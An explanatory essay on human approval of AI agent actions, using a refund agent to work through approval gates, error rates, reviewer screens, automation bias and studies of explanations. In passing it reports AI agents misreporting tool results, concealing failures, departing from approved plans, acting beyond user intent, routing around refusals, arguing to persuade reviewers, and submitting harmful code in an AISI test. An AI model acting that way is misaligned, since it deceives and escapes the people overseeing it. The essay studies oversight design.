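# Human Approval of AI Decisions: What It Requires, What It Catches and What It Costs

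## What it means to put a person in the loop

Human approval is a safeguard in which an automated system works out what to do and a person has to allow it before the system acts. Engineers call this "human in the loop", and it is one of the most common ways for companies to let AI software act for them while keeping a check on its mistakes.

Suppose a retailer uses an AI agent to handle refunds. An agent here is a language model that can call tools, which are functions for looking something up or taking an action, such as paying money into a customer's account. The agent proposes 1,000 refunds over a ten-hour day. One percent are wrong, so without review 10 customers a day would get money the company doesn't owe them, or the wrong sum. A reviewer spends 30 seconds checking each refund before the money moves. This takes 8 hours and 20 minutes a day, with a new case arriving every 36 seconds.

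The figures are invented, but the task is ordinary. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents*, written for companies building their first agent, gives refund approval as an example of a decision that suits an agent, because it takes judgment and has many exceptions. It also lists large refunds among the actions that should go to a person until the company has more confidence in the agent.

### One pass through the loop

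Suppose a customer writes that a kettle arrived cracked. The agent reads the message, looks up the order and decides on a $40 refund. It then produces a proposal, which is a request to run the payment tool with the order number and amount filled in, but no money has moved yet.

Next, execution pauses. The developer has marked the payment tool as needing approval, and the software around the model checks for that mark before it runs any tool. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* explains that, in the company's toolkit for building agents, the software records an interruption instead of running the tool, then returns the pending requests with a saved copy of the agent's state. The saved copy is needed because the reviewer may not answer right away. OpenAI's *Human-in-the-loop*, a more technical manual, explains how to store the state in a database, shut the process down and continue the same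 run when an answer comes.

The main difference between an approval gate and an instruction telling the model to ask first is that the gate's pause doesn't depend on the model behaving well. A model can ignore or misread an instruction. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, compare rules that only the model enforces to asking the agent to promise to behave. With a gate, the code that pays the customer can't run until it passes a check that the model doesn't run.

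The software then presents the case, in the simplest version as one line on a screen. OpenAI's sample program prints the name of the agent, the name of the tool and the values the agent wants to pass to it, then asks for a yes or a no. In the kettle example, the person would see the payment tool, an order number and $40, but not the customer's message. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls for showing the action, the agent's reason for it, what will change, and how to undo it.

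The reviewer can then have more options than yes or no. LangChain's *Human-in-the-loop*, the documentation for a software framework for building agents, describes four. The reviewer can approve the request, edit it (for example, by changing a $40 refund to $25), reject it with feedback, or respond in the tool's place. Responding is meant for tools that ask a person a question. LangChain warns against using it to turn down an action, because the model treats the reply as a successful result. If a refund reviewer typed "no, too much" as a response, the agent could proceed as if the payment had gone through.

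If the person approves, the tool runs and transfers the money. If the person refuses, the tool doesn't run, and the software sends the refusal back to the model as text. The model then continues and may make another proposal for the same customer.

The software behind this step can also fail in ways a reviewer would never see. LangChain lets a developer write a small test that pauses only certain calls, such as refunds above $50. The test runs again when the agent resumes, and if the result is different, the software runs the tool and ignores the reviewer's answer, even a rejection. Another failure can happen when a reviewer submits answers to several requests together and one answer is invalid. The tools for the other requests can then run while those requests still show as pending, and answering them again runs the tools a second time. The retailer could then pay the same customer twice,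 with a person's approval on both payments.

An approval process also needs a rule for when the reviewer doesn't respond. For agents doing cybersecurity work, OpenAI advises that the gate "fail closed", so that an action doesn't run if the review times out. *The Hitchhiker's Guide* also allows a repeated notification or a safe default.

The last step is to record what the agent proposed, what the reviewer decided, and what happened afterwards. This step is easy to skip because refunds still go out if no one does it. Without a record, though, a company can't tell how often its reviewer refuses a proposal or how often those refusals are right.

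### In, on and out of the loop

If the agent doesn't pause for approval, the arrangement has a different name. With a human *on* the loop, the agent pays refunds by itself while a person watches a dashboard and can stop it. With a human *out* of the loop, nobody watches the payments, and the company learns of the agent's errors from the accounts or from a complaint.

The main difference between having a person "in" the loop and "on" the loop is what happens when the person does nothing. If the reviewer steps away for ten minutes, about 17 refunds are delayed when the reviewer is in the loop, but go out unchecked when the reviewer is on the loop. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) oversees how EU institutions handle personal data. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) likewise describes the time before an output takes effect as the critical window, because a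 person can still prevent the harm.

Few companies would use one arrangement for everything an agent does. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* sorts actions into three tiers. Searches and calculations run without approval. Recoverable actions do too, but the user is notified and can undo them. Irreversible or high-stakes actions, such as sending money, require explicit approval first. The guide puts sending an email in the middle tier, which seems wrong, since nobody can unsend one, but sorting by reversibility is sound. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) concludes more generally that autonomy is a setting of the software around the model, which an operator can adjust for each task and tool. The refund agent, for example, could look up orders without approval but need it for every payment.

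Approval gates are common. Wang and colleagues surveyed 21 agent products as of April 2026 and found that 15 ask users to approve individual actions while the agent runs. *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* (2026) examined a public corpus of agent loops, in which an agent works through repeated steps without a fresh prompt for each, and found human approval in 36 percent of them. Approval was concentrated where an action was destructive, financial or external, or touched a live system. The two figures don't conflict, because the first covers products that offer approval and the second covers setups that use it.

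Wang and colleagues read the adoption figures as evidence that human participation makes agents more reliable than automated checks alone could. That inference is shaky. A vendor may ship an approval button because it catches errors or because customers and lawyers expect one, and a count of products doesn't show which.

### Where the idea comes from

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) traces the phrase "in the loop" to aviation, autonomous weapons and machine learning. The person in the loop has a different job in each field, which still causes confusion.

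The engineering strand is the oldest. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed the remote control of undersea vehicles and their mechanical arms, focusing on "supervisory control", in which a machine handles short stretches of work alone while a person sets the task, watches, and steps in when needed. Their laboratory at MIT was developing an arm that could take a nut off a bolt from a stored program. The operator, who would now be described as "on the loop", could take back control at any moment by pulling the control stick or pressing a stop button.

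Sheridan and Verplank also drew up a scale of ten levels of automation, which engineers still cite. At level 1 the person does everything. Over the next few levels the computer offers options, narrows them down and then suggests one. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the person consents. At level 6 it carries it out unless the person vetoes it in time. Above that, the computer acts first and the person finds out afterwards, if at all. The refund agent with its reviewer is at level 5, and the change from "in the loop" to "on the loop" comes between levels 5 and 6.

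Sheridan was surprised at how seriously people took the scale. Its weakness is that it has only one dimension, so more automation always means less human control. In 2000, he, Raja Parasuraman and Christopher Wickens instead split automation into four stages: gathering information, analyzing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. The refund agent completes the first three stages without a person, and the approval gate covers only the fourth. By the time the reviewer sees $40 on the screen, the agent has already decided which facts about the kettle matter.

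The distinction between having a human in, on or out of the loop comes from weapons policy. *Losing Humanity* (2012), a report by Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, sorted robotic weapons by how much a person is involved in their use of force. A weapon with a human in the loop selects targets and fires only on a human command. A weapon with a human on the loop selects targets and fires on its own, but an operator oversees it and can override it. A weapon with a human out of the loop selects targets and fires without any human input.

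Even then, the categories were not clear-cut. Human Rights Watch counted some on-the-loop weapons as fully autonomous because it judged their supervision too limited to matter. In the US defense directive on such weapons, by contrast, the term "autonomous weapon system" covered supervised weapons as well as unsupervised ones, as Human Rights Watch and IHRC's *Review of US Policy on Killer Robots* (2013) pointed out. The worry about approval in name only is about as old as these terms. *Losing Humanity* quotes a US Army lawyer, Jeffrey Thurnher, who supported autonomous weapons but warned that oversight would not work if the operator were merely a rubber stamp.

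In machine learning, "human in the loop" usually means that people label examples for a model to learn from, often the examples that will teach it the most. These labels improve a later version of the model but don't stop the current version's decisions from taking effect.

Mitchell and colleagues observe that, with AI agents, one person now does all of this. When the refund reviewer clicks "approve", they are supposed to have checked for mistakes, and the click authorizes the payment and may also become training data. A click can do one of these jobs without doing the others. If the reviewer approves without reading, the software still treats the payment as authorized, but the reviewer has checked nothing, and a model trained on that click would learn from a judgment that nobody made.

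### Counting the errors that get through

How much protection does the reviewer give? Two quantities settle most of it. *Coverage*, written c, is the share of decisions that a person checks. The *detection rate*, written d, is the share of wrong decisions reaching the reviewer that the reviewer refuses. Let N be the number of decisions and p the share of them that are wrong. The agent then makes N × p errors. The reviewer sees a fraction c of those and refuses a fraction d of what they see, which leaves

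**errors that get through = N × p × (1 − c × d)**

For the refund agent, N is 1,000 and p is 0.01, so the agent makes 10 errors a day. This example assumes a detection rate of 0.6. If the reviewer checks every refund, c is 1 and 10 × (1 − 0.6) = 4 errors get through. If the reviewer checks a random tenth of the refunds before payment, c is 0.1 and 10 × (1 − 0.06) = 9.4 get through. Checking a tenth takes 50 minutes instead of more than eight hours, and it stops roughly one error every two days.

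Because the formula multiplies c and d, a low value of either limits the share of errors caught, however high the other is. A reviewer who sees a tenth of the refunds and catches every error in them lets 9 errors a day through, as does a reviewer who sees every refund but catches only one error in ten. The statement "A person approves every refund" describes only c, and it can be true even if the review catches almost no errors.

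The formula leaves out *false rejections*, the sound decisions that a reviewer refuses. A reviewer who refused everything would have a perfect detection rate but would also refuse every sound refund. Even a low rate of false rejections matters because sound refunds far outnumber wrong ones. Suppose the reviewer checks everything, catches 6 of the 10 errors, and refuses one in every hundred sound refunds. With 990 sound refunds a day, about 10 customers are denied money they were owed, so about 10 of the day's 16 refusals are mistakes.

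The formula also treats a refusal as final, which the software does not guarantee. If the agent resubmitted every wrong refund that the reviewer refused once, and the reviewer judged it afresh with the same 0.6 chance of catching the error, 6.4 errors would get through each day instead of 4. The formula counts a wrong refund of $5 the same as one of $5,000. It also assumes that the refunds sent to the reviewer are no more error-prone than the rest. If the company picks out suspicious cases for review, c must be the share of wrong decisions that reach the reviewer, which can be much higher than the share of all decisions that do.

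The biggest simplification is to treat c and d as independent numbers that a company can set. Coverage takes time and money. Detection depends on what the reviewer can see, automation bias (the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when other evidence contradicts it), and approval fatigue (the decline in scrutiny as requests pile up). Because of fatigue, raising c may lower d. The following sections examine what determines c and d, and how much time and money they require.

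## What the reviewer needs to see

The detection rate depends first on what appears on the reviewer's screen. If the refund screen leaves out the price a customer paid, then unless they find it somewhere else, even careful reviewers will approve refunds for the wrong amount, because nothing on the screen looks wrong.

To judge a proposed action, a reviewer needs to know:

- exactly what the software will do, including the values it will use
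- what the action will affect, such as a bank card or a file
- what will change as a result
- whether anyone can undo it
- what the user asked for
- what evidence supports the action, apart from the AI's own account.

Evidence from outside the AI is the easiest of these to overlook. An agent that has misread an order will usually describe the refund in a way that fits its misreading, so the amount and the reason will agree but still be wrong.

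Suppose the cracked kettle was on sale. The customer paid $25, but the agent used the list price and proposed a refund of $40. The same proposal could reach the reviewer in either of these forms:

| | Poor screen | Good screen |
|---|---|---|
| Action | Run refund tool, $40 | Pay the customer $40 |
| Target | Order 58213 | The card that paid for order 58213 |
| Result | Not shown | Refunds on this order rise from $0 to $40, and the customer keeps the kettle |
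| Can anyone undo it? | Not shown | Only if the customer sends the money back |
| Request | Agent's summary: "Item damaged, full refund due" | Customer's message: "My kettle arrived cracked. Can I have my money back?" |
| Outside evidence | None | Order database: one kettle, list price $40, customer paid $25. Customer's photo of the crack |

The agent's summary on the poor screen is true. The item is damaged and the customer is due a full refund, so a reviewer would probably approve the refund. On the good screen, $40 appears near $25, and the reviewer can change the amount before the refund is sent.

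This only works if the software takes the price straight from the order database. If the agent copies the price into its proposal, the reviewer may just see the agent's mistake twice. The screen also has to be short. With 30 seconds per refund, a reviewer won't find the $25 in a full order history and three pages of refund policy.

### From a cue to a refusal

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes monitoring as a search for cues, which are pieces of information suggesting that something is wrong. The overseer gathers cues until there is enough evidence to step in. For this to work, a cue has to be available, and the overseer has to detect it and interpret it correctly. These three conditions help to locate where a review goes wrong.

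In the kettle case, the cue is the $25. It isn't available if it is in a database the reviewer can't open or arrives after the payment. The reviewer may fail to detect it if it appears in small print at the bottom of the screen. They may also see both figures and misinterpret them, for example by assuming the extra $15 was for delivery.

Some errors go undetected at each of these points. Suppose the screen contains the necessary cue for 8 of the day's 10 wrong refunds. The reviewer notices the cue in 7 of them and understands it in 6, which gives the detection rate of 0.6 assumed earlier. Training the reviewer would not help with the 2 refunds whose cue is missing from the screen. A perfect screen and a tired reviewer could also produce a rate of 0.6, but the company would then need a different fix.

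Gaube and colleagues add two conditions for intervening. The overseer must have the authority, skill and willingness to act, and the intervention must be practical in the time available. A reviewer who spots the $25 but expects trouble from a manager for slowing the queue may approve the $40 anyway.

The framework draws on earlier research and a 2025 seminar, and includes no new measurements. Gaube and colleagues turned it into a template and filled it in for hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. The hiring example revealed that two overseers could each leave the oversight to the other. That is useful to know, but we can't infer from it how many more errors a company would catch by using the template.

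Reviewers also need to know what kinds of mistakes the agent tends to make. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) asked four groups of psychologists and computer scientists to check an AI system's grading of student tests. Participants had a sample solution and 20 minutes to check 82 answers, or about 15 seconds each. Many went through the tests one by one, which they found ineffective and frustrating. Among other things, they wanted to understand what the AI was good and bad at. A refund reviewer who was told that the agent often misses sale prices would know where to spend their 30 seconds. However, the workshops didn't test whether giving participants the interface they wanted improved their checking.

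### Why agents are harder to review

The kettle is an easy case because the error involves only two numbers. An agent that writes software, by contrast, may take many steps to finish one task. According to Mitchell and colleagues, its overseer would have to follow the agent's written reasoning, the tools it picks, the values it passes to them, its plans, and its exchanges with other components. The agent produces all this faster than a person can read it. Even a simple question, such as why the agent changed its plan, can be impossible to answer.

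Technical commands cause a separate problem because their text often doesn't show what they will do. A single line can delete every file whose name matches a pattern. The reviewer sees the pattern, but the files deleted depend on what is in the folder when the command runs. To judge the request, the reviewer has to know the command language and check the folder. A better approval screen would list the files that the command would delete.

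An agent's summary would make all this easier to read, but the reviewer would then be relying on evidence written by the system under review. Mitchell and colleagues cite research showing that agents can misreport what a tool returned, give reasons that didn't drive their actions, and conceal failures in their reports. For example, a refund agent could state that the order lookup returned $40 when it returned $25. Experienced developers also tend to treat an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do. If the agent departs from the plan, its actions differ from what the developer approved.

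A doubtful reviewer is better off opening the order record than asking the agent whether it is sure. The D^3 Institute at Harvard describes research in which professionals tried to validate a model's output, and the model could respond with counterarguments aimed at persuading them.

Review can still work when the person examines what they are approving. During a July 2026 test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), an AI agent submitted harmful code to a real open-source project, and a human maintainer caught it and refused approval. AISI's *Incident Report* credits human review with helping to limit the damage, but warns that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on human vigilance rather than a technical barrier.

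### What practitioners look at

In *Let the Agent Do It?* (October 2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues studied how people handle these requests at work. They interviewed 18 software practitioners who use AI agents, then surveyed 115 more to see whether they recognized the same patterns. The questions about permission requests went only to the 107 respondents who had noticed agents asking for permission or weren't sure whether they had.

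Almost half of the interviewees said they understood their agent's behavior only partly or not at all. Among survey respondents, 73 percent said they understood it fully, but 63 percent sometimes doubted that agents were doing what they claimed. One interviewee said they trusted the tool, but "that doesn't mean it does what it claims to".

When a request appeared, 48 percent of respondents said they read it carefully and 34 percent said they skimmed it. Many looked at one part, such as the name of the file (32 percent) or the command or title (25 percent). About a fifth approved by default. Respondents could choose several answers. So reviewers will often not read a cue outside the file name or the title, even if it is on the screen.

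Respondents based their decisions on much the same information as that listed at the start of this section. Of these respondents, 98 percent were more willing to let an agent read something than to grant other kinds of access. About three quarters examined requests to write, delete or gain wider system privileges more closely. Two thirds were less likely to approve a request that didn't fit the task they had set. Interviewees also cared whether they could recover from a mistake, and one relied on backups to do so.

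Current tools often leave people to work out for themselves what an action will do and whether it can be undone. One interviewee approved an action expecting one result, and the agent did something different. Another gave an agent access to a whole workspace so that it could change one project, and it changed other projects too. The agent had permission to change them, but the user hadn't asked it to. Salerno and colleagues therefore recommend that permission systems separate what an agent is allowed to do from what the user meant it to do. They also want prompts to show whether and how an action can be undone, and to warn users more strongly when it can't.

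Refusals can be just as unclear. After one interviewee turned down several requests, the agent stopped asking and continued another way, and the interviewee couldn't tell whether the new approach was consistent with the refusals. A reviewer who rejects the $40 refund may mean "not this amount" or "no refund for this customer", and the screen should let them specify which.

Of the practitioners, 58 percent asked for lasting records of what the agent did, but 42 percent said they sometimes cut short or skipped reviewing its reasoning because of time, fatigue or overload. Salerno and colleagues conclude that tools should make important information easier to find, which seems right.

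Volunteers reported all of this about themselves. In the same survey, 70 percent said they paid close attention to permissions, which is hard to reconcile with the 48 percent who said they read the requests carefully. The study also didn't check whether anyone's decisions were correct, so people who say they examine deletions more closely may not catch more of the bad ones.

### Whether explanations help

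A popular remedy is to have the AI give its reasons, in the hope that the reviewer will notice a flaw in them and refuse. This works only if explanations help people tell good proposals from bad ones. If people simply agree more often with both, the explanations have made the AI more convincing without improving the review.

*Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) reports a field experiment in which 228 people screened 48 real entries to a competition for health innovations. Some worked alone. Others saw a pass or fail recommendation from OpenAI's language model GPT-4, with or without a written rationale. Judged against in-depth expert evaluations, screeners with either kind of AI help did better than those working alone. Those who saw rationales followed the AI more often than those who saw only its recommendation,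 but their decisions were no better, and they may have rejected more of the promising unconventional ideas.

*The Narrative AI Advantage?* (2025), an earlier version of the study, found that the AI's rationales made no significant difference on objective criteria, which a screener could check against the application. On subjective criteria, screeners followed the AI 12 percentage points more often when it gave a rationale. The rationales affected experts as much as everyone else.

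A later version is less favorable to explanations. Wright (2026) reports in *AI explanations may do more harm than good* that the researchers now find that recommendations alone improved decisions, while recommendations with rationales did not. People who saw rationales made fewer "productive overrides", in which a person correctly rejects the AI's advice. One reason for caution is that nobody knows for certain which innovations deserved to pass, so a recommendation counts as "wrong" if an expert panel disagreed with it.

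In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) avoided that difficulty by using questions with known answers. They asked 320 people to predict whether a student had passed a course or whether a person earned above a certain income. Everyone saw a prediction from a language model that was right about 70 percent of the time. Some also saw an explanation, written in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. Explanations made people follow the model more often, both when it was right and when it was wrong, and people's accuracy didn't change meaningfully. In *Beyond Predictions*, a 2025 experiment, explaining the AI's confidence in its advice also raised the odds that people followed it, by 35 percent for right and wrong advice combined.

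Perhaps an explanation weakens a check because people read it instead of the evidence. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) tracked users' eyes as they considered AI advice about a shift plan. When the screen showed explanations, users looked more at the explanation and less at the plan they were supposed to be judging. They valued the explanations, but didn't accept significantly more or less of the advice.

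Some people don't want an explanation. *Employees Aren't Questioning AI Advice Enough* (Rand, 2026) describes an experiment by Alex Chan of Harvard Business School in which participants played loan officers. They often chose not to see why an AI had rated one borrower as riskier than another, even though the explanation could have revealed that race or gender played a part. They were most likely to skip it when their bonus depended on repayment.

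Some evidence favors explanations. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), they raised the share of correct advice that people followed from 69.9 to 74.6 percent. People still accepted most of the wrong advice, overriding it 40.0 percent of the time without explanations and 37.7 percent with them, a difference small enough to be chance.

Results like these can mislead when errors are rare, because a reviewer's accuracy can rise while they catch fewer errors. Suppose that explanations make the refund reviewer a little more trusting. False rejections fall from 10 a day to 8, and caught errors fall from 6 to 5. The reviewer now makes 13 mistakes a day instead of 14, so accuracy has risen, but the company pays out one more wrong refund a day. A company that added the review to stop wrong payments should check the detection rate separately from accuracy.

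Explanations help more clearly when they give people something they lack. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalyzed an experiment in which people tried to spot deceptive text, which they did badly on their own. All three types of explanation it tested improved their decisions. How hard an explanation is to check also matters. Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* describes a reading task in which checking the AI's explanation was as hard as doing the task from scratch, and people accepted the AI's answer without checking. People are more likely to engage with an explanation that is simpler than the task.

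An explanation is most useful when it makes a specific claim and the screen shows the evidence beside it. If the refund agent writes "a full refund is appropriate because the item arrived damaged", the reviewer has nothing to check the amount against. A reviewer who sees "The customer paid $40" next to the order record can tell in two seconds if the figure is wrong.

### Judging before seeing the answer

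Another approach is to hide the AI's answer until the reviewer has formed their own. This is meant to reduce anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. Mitchell and colleagues note that people are more likely to agree with an AI's decision if they see it before making up their own minds.

In the refund queue, the reviewer would see the customer's message, the photo and the order record, and would enter an amount before the software showed the agent's proposed $40. If the reviewer entered $25, the software would hold the payment. Even a reviewer who would have approved $40 without checking would have to look up the price to enter an amount.

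A persuasive explanation can still mislead people who judge first. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), people could switch from their own answer after seeing the AI's. Written explanations misled 73.3 percent of those with no prior experience of AI into trusting a wrong suggestion, compared with 36.9 percent of those with experience. Sending a mismatch to a second person would therefore be safer than asking the first reviewer to reconsider.

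Making people think harder may not be enough either. *AI Watchdog* (2026) tested ways to protect people from AI conversations that steered them toward poor choices. Without protection, people followed the AI's recommendation 71.7 percent of the time. Well-timed feedback cut this to 53.7 percent. In one scenario, the share who picked a worse and more expensive hotel fell from 50 to 13 percent. Adding "cognitive forcing", a step meant to make people stop and think, brought no further improvement, and the results were slightly worse. The participants were being steered by a chatbot, so the numbers may not carry over to a refund queue.

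Judging first also takes effort, which people tend to avoid. Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* cites an analysis of more than 100 studies that found this tendency across a wide range of tasks. If the reviewer works out every refund from scratch, the agent saves the company little of that work. The retailer might therefore use this method only for large refunds, or on a few cases a day to see how often the reviewer's answer differs from the agent's.

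## How well people judge decisions an AI has already made

Even a good screen often leaves the reviewer unsure. A customer's photo might show a crack or just a scratch, and a customer who paid for two kettles might be owed for one or both. The reviewer must decide how much doubt justifies refusing approval. Two reviewers who are equally good at spotting errors can catch very different shares of them because one refuses on weaker evidence.

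### Catching more errors by refusing more refunds

Signal detection theory is a method psychologists use to study decisions based on uncertain evidence. It measures separately how well someone can distinguish two kinds of cases and how readily they give one of the two answers (Wixted, 2026, *Signal Detection Theory*). *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies it to people who oversee AI.

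Imagine that each refund gives the reviewer an impression of how wrong it looks. Wrong refunds look worse on average, but some sound ones look odd and some wrong ones look fine. *Sensitivity* is the distance between the two averages. The *threshold* is how wrong a refund has to look before the reviewer refuses it. The detection rate and the false rejection rate (the share of sound refunds that the reviewer refuses) are enough to calculate both:

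**sensitivity = z(detection rate) − z(false rejection rate)**

**threshold = −½ × [z(detection rate) + z(false rejection rate)]**

The function z converts a share into a position on a bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle, so z(0.5) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. The formulas assume that impressions of sound refunds and impressions of wrong refunds form two bell curves of equal width.

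The refund reviewer catches 6 of the day's 10 errors and refuses 1 in 100 sound refunds. This gives a sensitivity of 2.58 and a threshold of 1.04. The table shows the effect of changing the threshold while the sensitivity stays at 2.58.

| Reviewer | Threshold | Wrong refunds refused, of 10 | Sound refunds refused, of 990 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very trusting | 1.80 | 3 | 1 |
| As assumed so far | 1.04 | 6 | 10 |
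| Suspicious | 0.36 | 8 | 50 |
| Very suspicious | about 0 | 9 | 99 |

The last reviewer catches three times as many errors as the first, but is no better at telling a wrong refund from a sound one. A reviewer who ignored the screen and refused 60 percent of refunds at random would also have a detection rate of 0.6, but would refuse 594 sound refunds a day and have a sensitivity of zero.

The company can improve sensitivity only by giving the reviewer better evidence, more skill or more time. If a clearer screen let the reviewer catch 8 errors while still refusing only 10 sound refunds, sensitivity would rise to 3.17.

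The share of correct answers doesn't separate sensitivity from the tendency to say "yes" either. Wixted compares two people who are asked whether they have seen each of a set of faces before. One says "yes" to 84 percent of the old faces and 16 percent of the new ones. The other says "yes" to 98 percent of the old faces and 50 percent of the new ones. On a test with equal numbers of old and new faces, the first person scores 84 percent and the second 74 percent. Their sensitivity is about the same, and their scores differ because the second person says "yes" more readily.

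A test of reviewers has to include both good and bad decisions. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) does this with 18 actions by an AI assistant, 11 that the user's task requires and 7 that go further than the user wanted.

Sensitivity is also hard to measure from a small number of errors. A reviewer who catches all 10 errors in a day has, by the formula, infinite sensitivity. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) recommends a standard correction, which adds a half to the number caught and one to the number of errors, giving 10.5 out of 11, or 95 percent. It also advises combining several tests, because one day's 10 errors are too few to measure a reviewer reliably.

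### How suspicious a reviewer should be

The best threshold depends on how common errors are and what each kind of mistake costs. Suppose a missed error costs the retailer $40, and a false rejection costs $10 in complaints and extra work. It then makes sense to refuse a refund if the chance that it is wrong is above 20 percent. At exactly 20 percent, approving and refusing have the same expected cost, because 0.2 × $40 and 0.8 × $10 both equal $8.

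*Measuring the Human Contribution* gives the general rule in terms of evidence. If we leave out any extra value for correct decisions, the reviewer should refuse when the evidence is at least this many times as likely to come from a wrong refund as from a sound one:

**(share sound ÷ share wrong) × (cost of a false rejection ÷ cost of a missed error)**

For the refund agent this is 99 × 10 ÷ 40, or about 25. The evidence must be that strong because the reviewer starts out knowing that 99 in 100 refunds are sound.

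At these costs, the agent's 10 errors would cost the retailer $400 a day if nobody reviewed them. The reviewer's mistakes cost about $260 a day. The suspicious reviewer catches 8 of the 10 errors but makes mistakes that cost about $580 a day, so the retailer would lose less money with no reviewer, even before counting wages.

If the company improves the agent until only one refund in a thousand is wrong, the evidence has to be about 250 times as likely to come from a wrong refund as from a sound one to justify a rejection. A reviewer who always used the best threshold, and whose sensitivity stayed the same, would have caught about half the errors before the improvement but would now catch only about a fifth. This can happen even if the reviewer isn't tired or lazy, because doubtful-looking refunds are now nearly always sound and it makes sense to approve more of them.

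This matters most when a missed error would be very expensive. If a missed error cost $400 instead of $40, the required strength of evidence would return to about 25, and the reviewer should be as suspicious as before. A single approval policy for small and large refunds would therefore be wrong for at least one of them.

### Trusting the AI too much or too little

*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), by De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, describes two forms of automation bias. In an error of commission, a person acts on a wrong recommendation, as when the reviewer approves $40 for a $25 kettle. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the system didn't flag it. Earlier studies found that complex tasks and time pressure make people rely too much on automation, and that holding them accountable makes them rely on it less.

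Experience doesn't reliably protect people from being misled by an AI's mistakes. The EDPS describes a 2023 study in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI. When the suggestions were wrong, the radiologists' accuracy fell significantly, whatever their level of experience.

Automation bias can affect both quantities in the formulas. A reviewer who trusts the agent may demand stronger evidence before refusing, which raises the threshold. They may also stop opening the order record, which lowers sensitivity. Lower sensitivity is worse, because the reviewer would miss errors they could have caught without wrongly rejecting more decisions.

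*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026), an experiment with 290 people, found a change in the threshold but not in sensitivity. Participants judged whether a set of 16 words contained a particular theme. Some worked without AI. Others saw a yes-or-no recommendation from GPT-4, which came alone, with an explanation, or with tools for exploring other interpretations. A final group had the tools but no recommendation. Benk and Miller set the AI's accuracy at 70 percent.

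All three groups that saw a recommendation needed less evidence to say that the theme was present. The group with only the tools didn't differ significantly from people working without AI. Overall accuracy was similar in every group, so a manager who checked only accuracy would have missed the change. Decisions took an average of 48.5 seconds with only the tools and 28.9 seconds with only a recommendation.

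Benk and Miller conclude that expertise gives no protection against this shift, but their participants were members of the public solving word puzzles, so this is weak evidence about professionals. Another limitation is that people became more willing to say "yes, the theme is there", which isn't quite the same as becoming more willing to agree with the AI.

The opposite problem is *algorithm aversion*, in which people ignore good advice from an algorithm, often after seeing it make a mistake. Research reviewed by De-Arteaga and colleagues found that people rely on a system less when they see it repeat a mistake, but that having some control over its output can counter this. Suppose the agent pays a customer $4,000 instead of $40 and the reviewer gets the blame. The next week, the reviewer might behave like the suspicious reviewer in the table. The detection rate would go up, and a manager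 might conclude that the reviewer had learned something, but the reviewer would also make 40 more false rejections a day.

Reviewers may also follow an AI to protect themselves. The EDPS notes that people may hesitate to override a system because they fear the consequences if the system turns out to be right. Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, studied bail judges who received algorithmic recommendations in only some cases. In marginal cases, recommendations to be lenient raised the number of lenient decisions by 30 to 40 percent. McKay (2025), in *Who decides?*, points out that adding a recommendation changed judges' decisions even when the algorithm's predictions of risk stayed the same. Albright's explanation is that judges suffer less for a mistake when they can share the blame with a recommendation.

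### When people make the AI's decisions worse

Several studies have found that when people change an AI's decisions, the ones they change are often not mainly the wrong ones. Distrust and deference both do more harm as a result.

Oxford Law Blogs' *Putting a Human in the Loop* summarizes an experiment that Daniela Sele and Marina Chugunova ran in 2021 with 292 students at ETH Zurich. The students used short personal profiles to predict how well other people had done on a math test. They could get an estimate from a statistical model or from humans. The two sources gave almost identical estimates, and the students knew the sources were equally accurate on average.

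When the students had to accept the estimate as it was, they chose the algorithm over the human source 66 percent of the time. Letting them adjust the estimate raised that share by 7 percentage points, but their adjustments made the final predictions less accurate. They adjusted estimates with large errors less often, and by less, than estimates with small errors.

Part of the reason may be that the students couldn't spot the large errors. A model makes a large error when someone does much better or worse than their profile suggests, and the students had only the profile. The refund reviewer with the poor screen had the same problem, because the screen left out the price the customer paid.

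The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether professionals would correct an AI that discriminates. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany for the study, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. Each professional chose between two applicants for a job or a loan, 12 times. The applicants were real people who had earlier done sums or taken part in a lending game, and the professionals' pay depended on how well an applicant they chose had done.

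About a third of the professionals worked alone. Another third saw grades from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest saw grades from a "generic" AI that favored men and Germans. The researchers told people which AI they had, and warned those with the generic one that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

The professionals followed both AIs equally often. Even when the AI graded one applicant much higher than the other, they chose that applicant only about 55 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. Most would have earned more by following the AI every time. But the biased, generic AI still affected their choices. People working alone tended to favor women, people with the fair AI showed no gender preference, and people with the generic AI favored men. The generic AI also led to discrimination against Italians.

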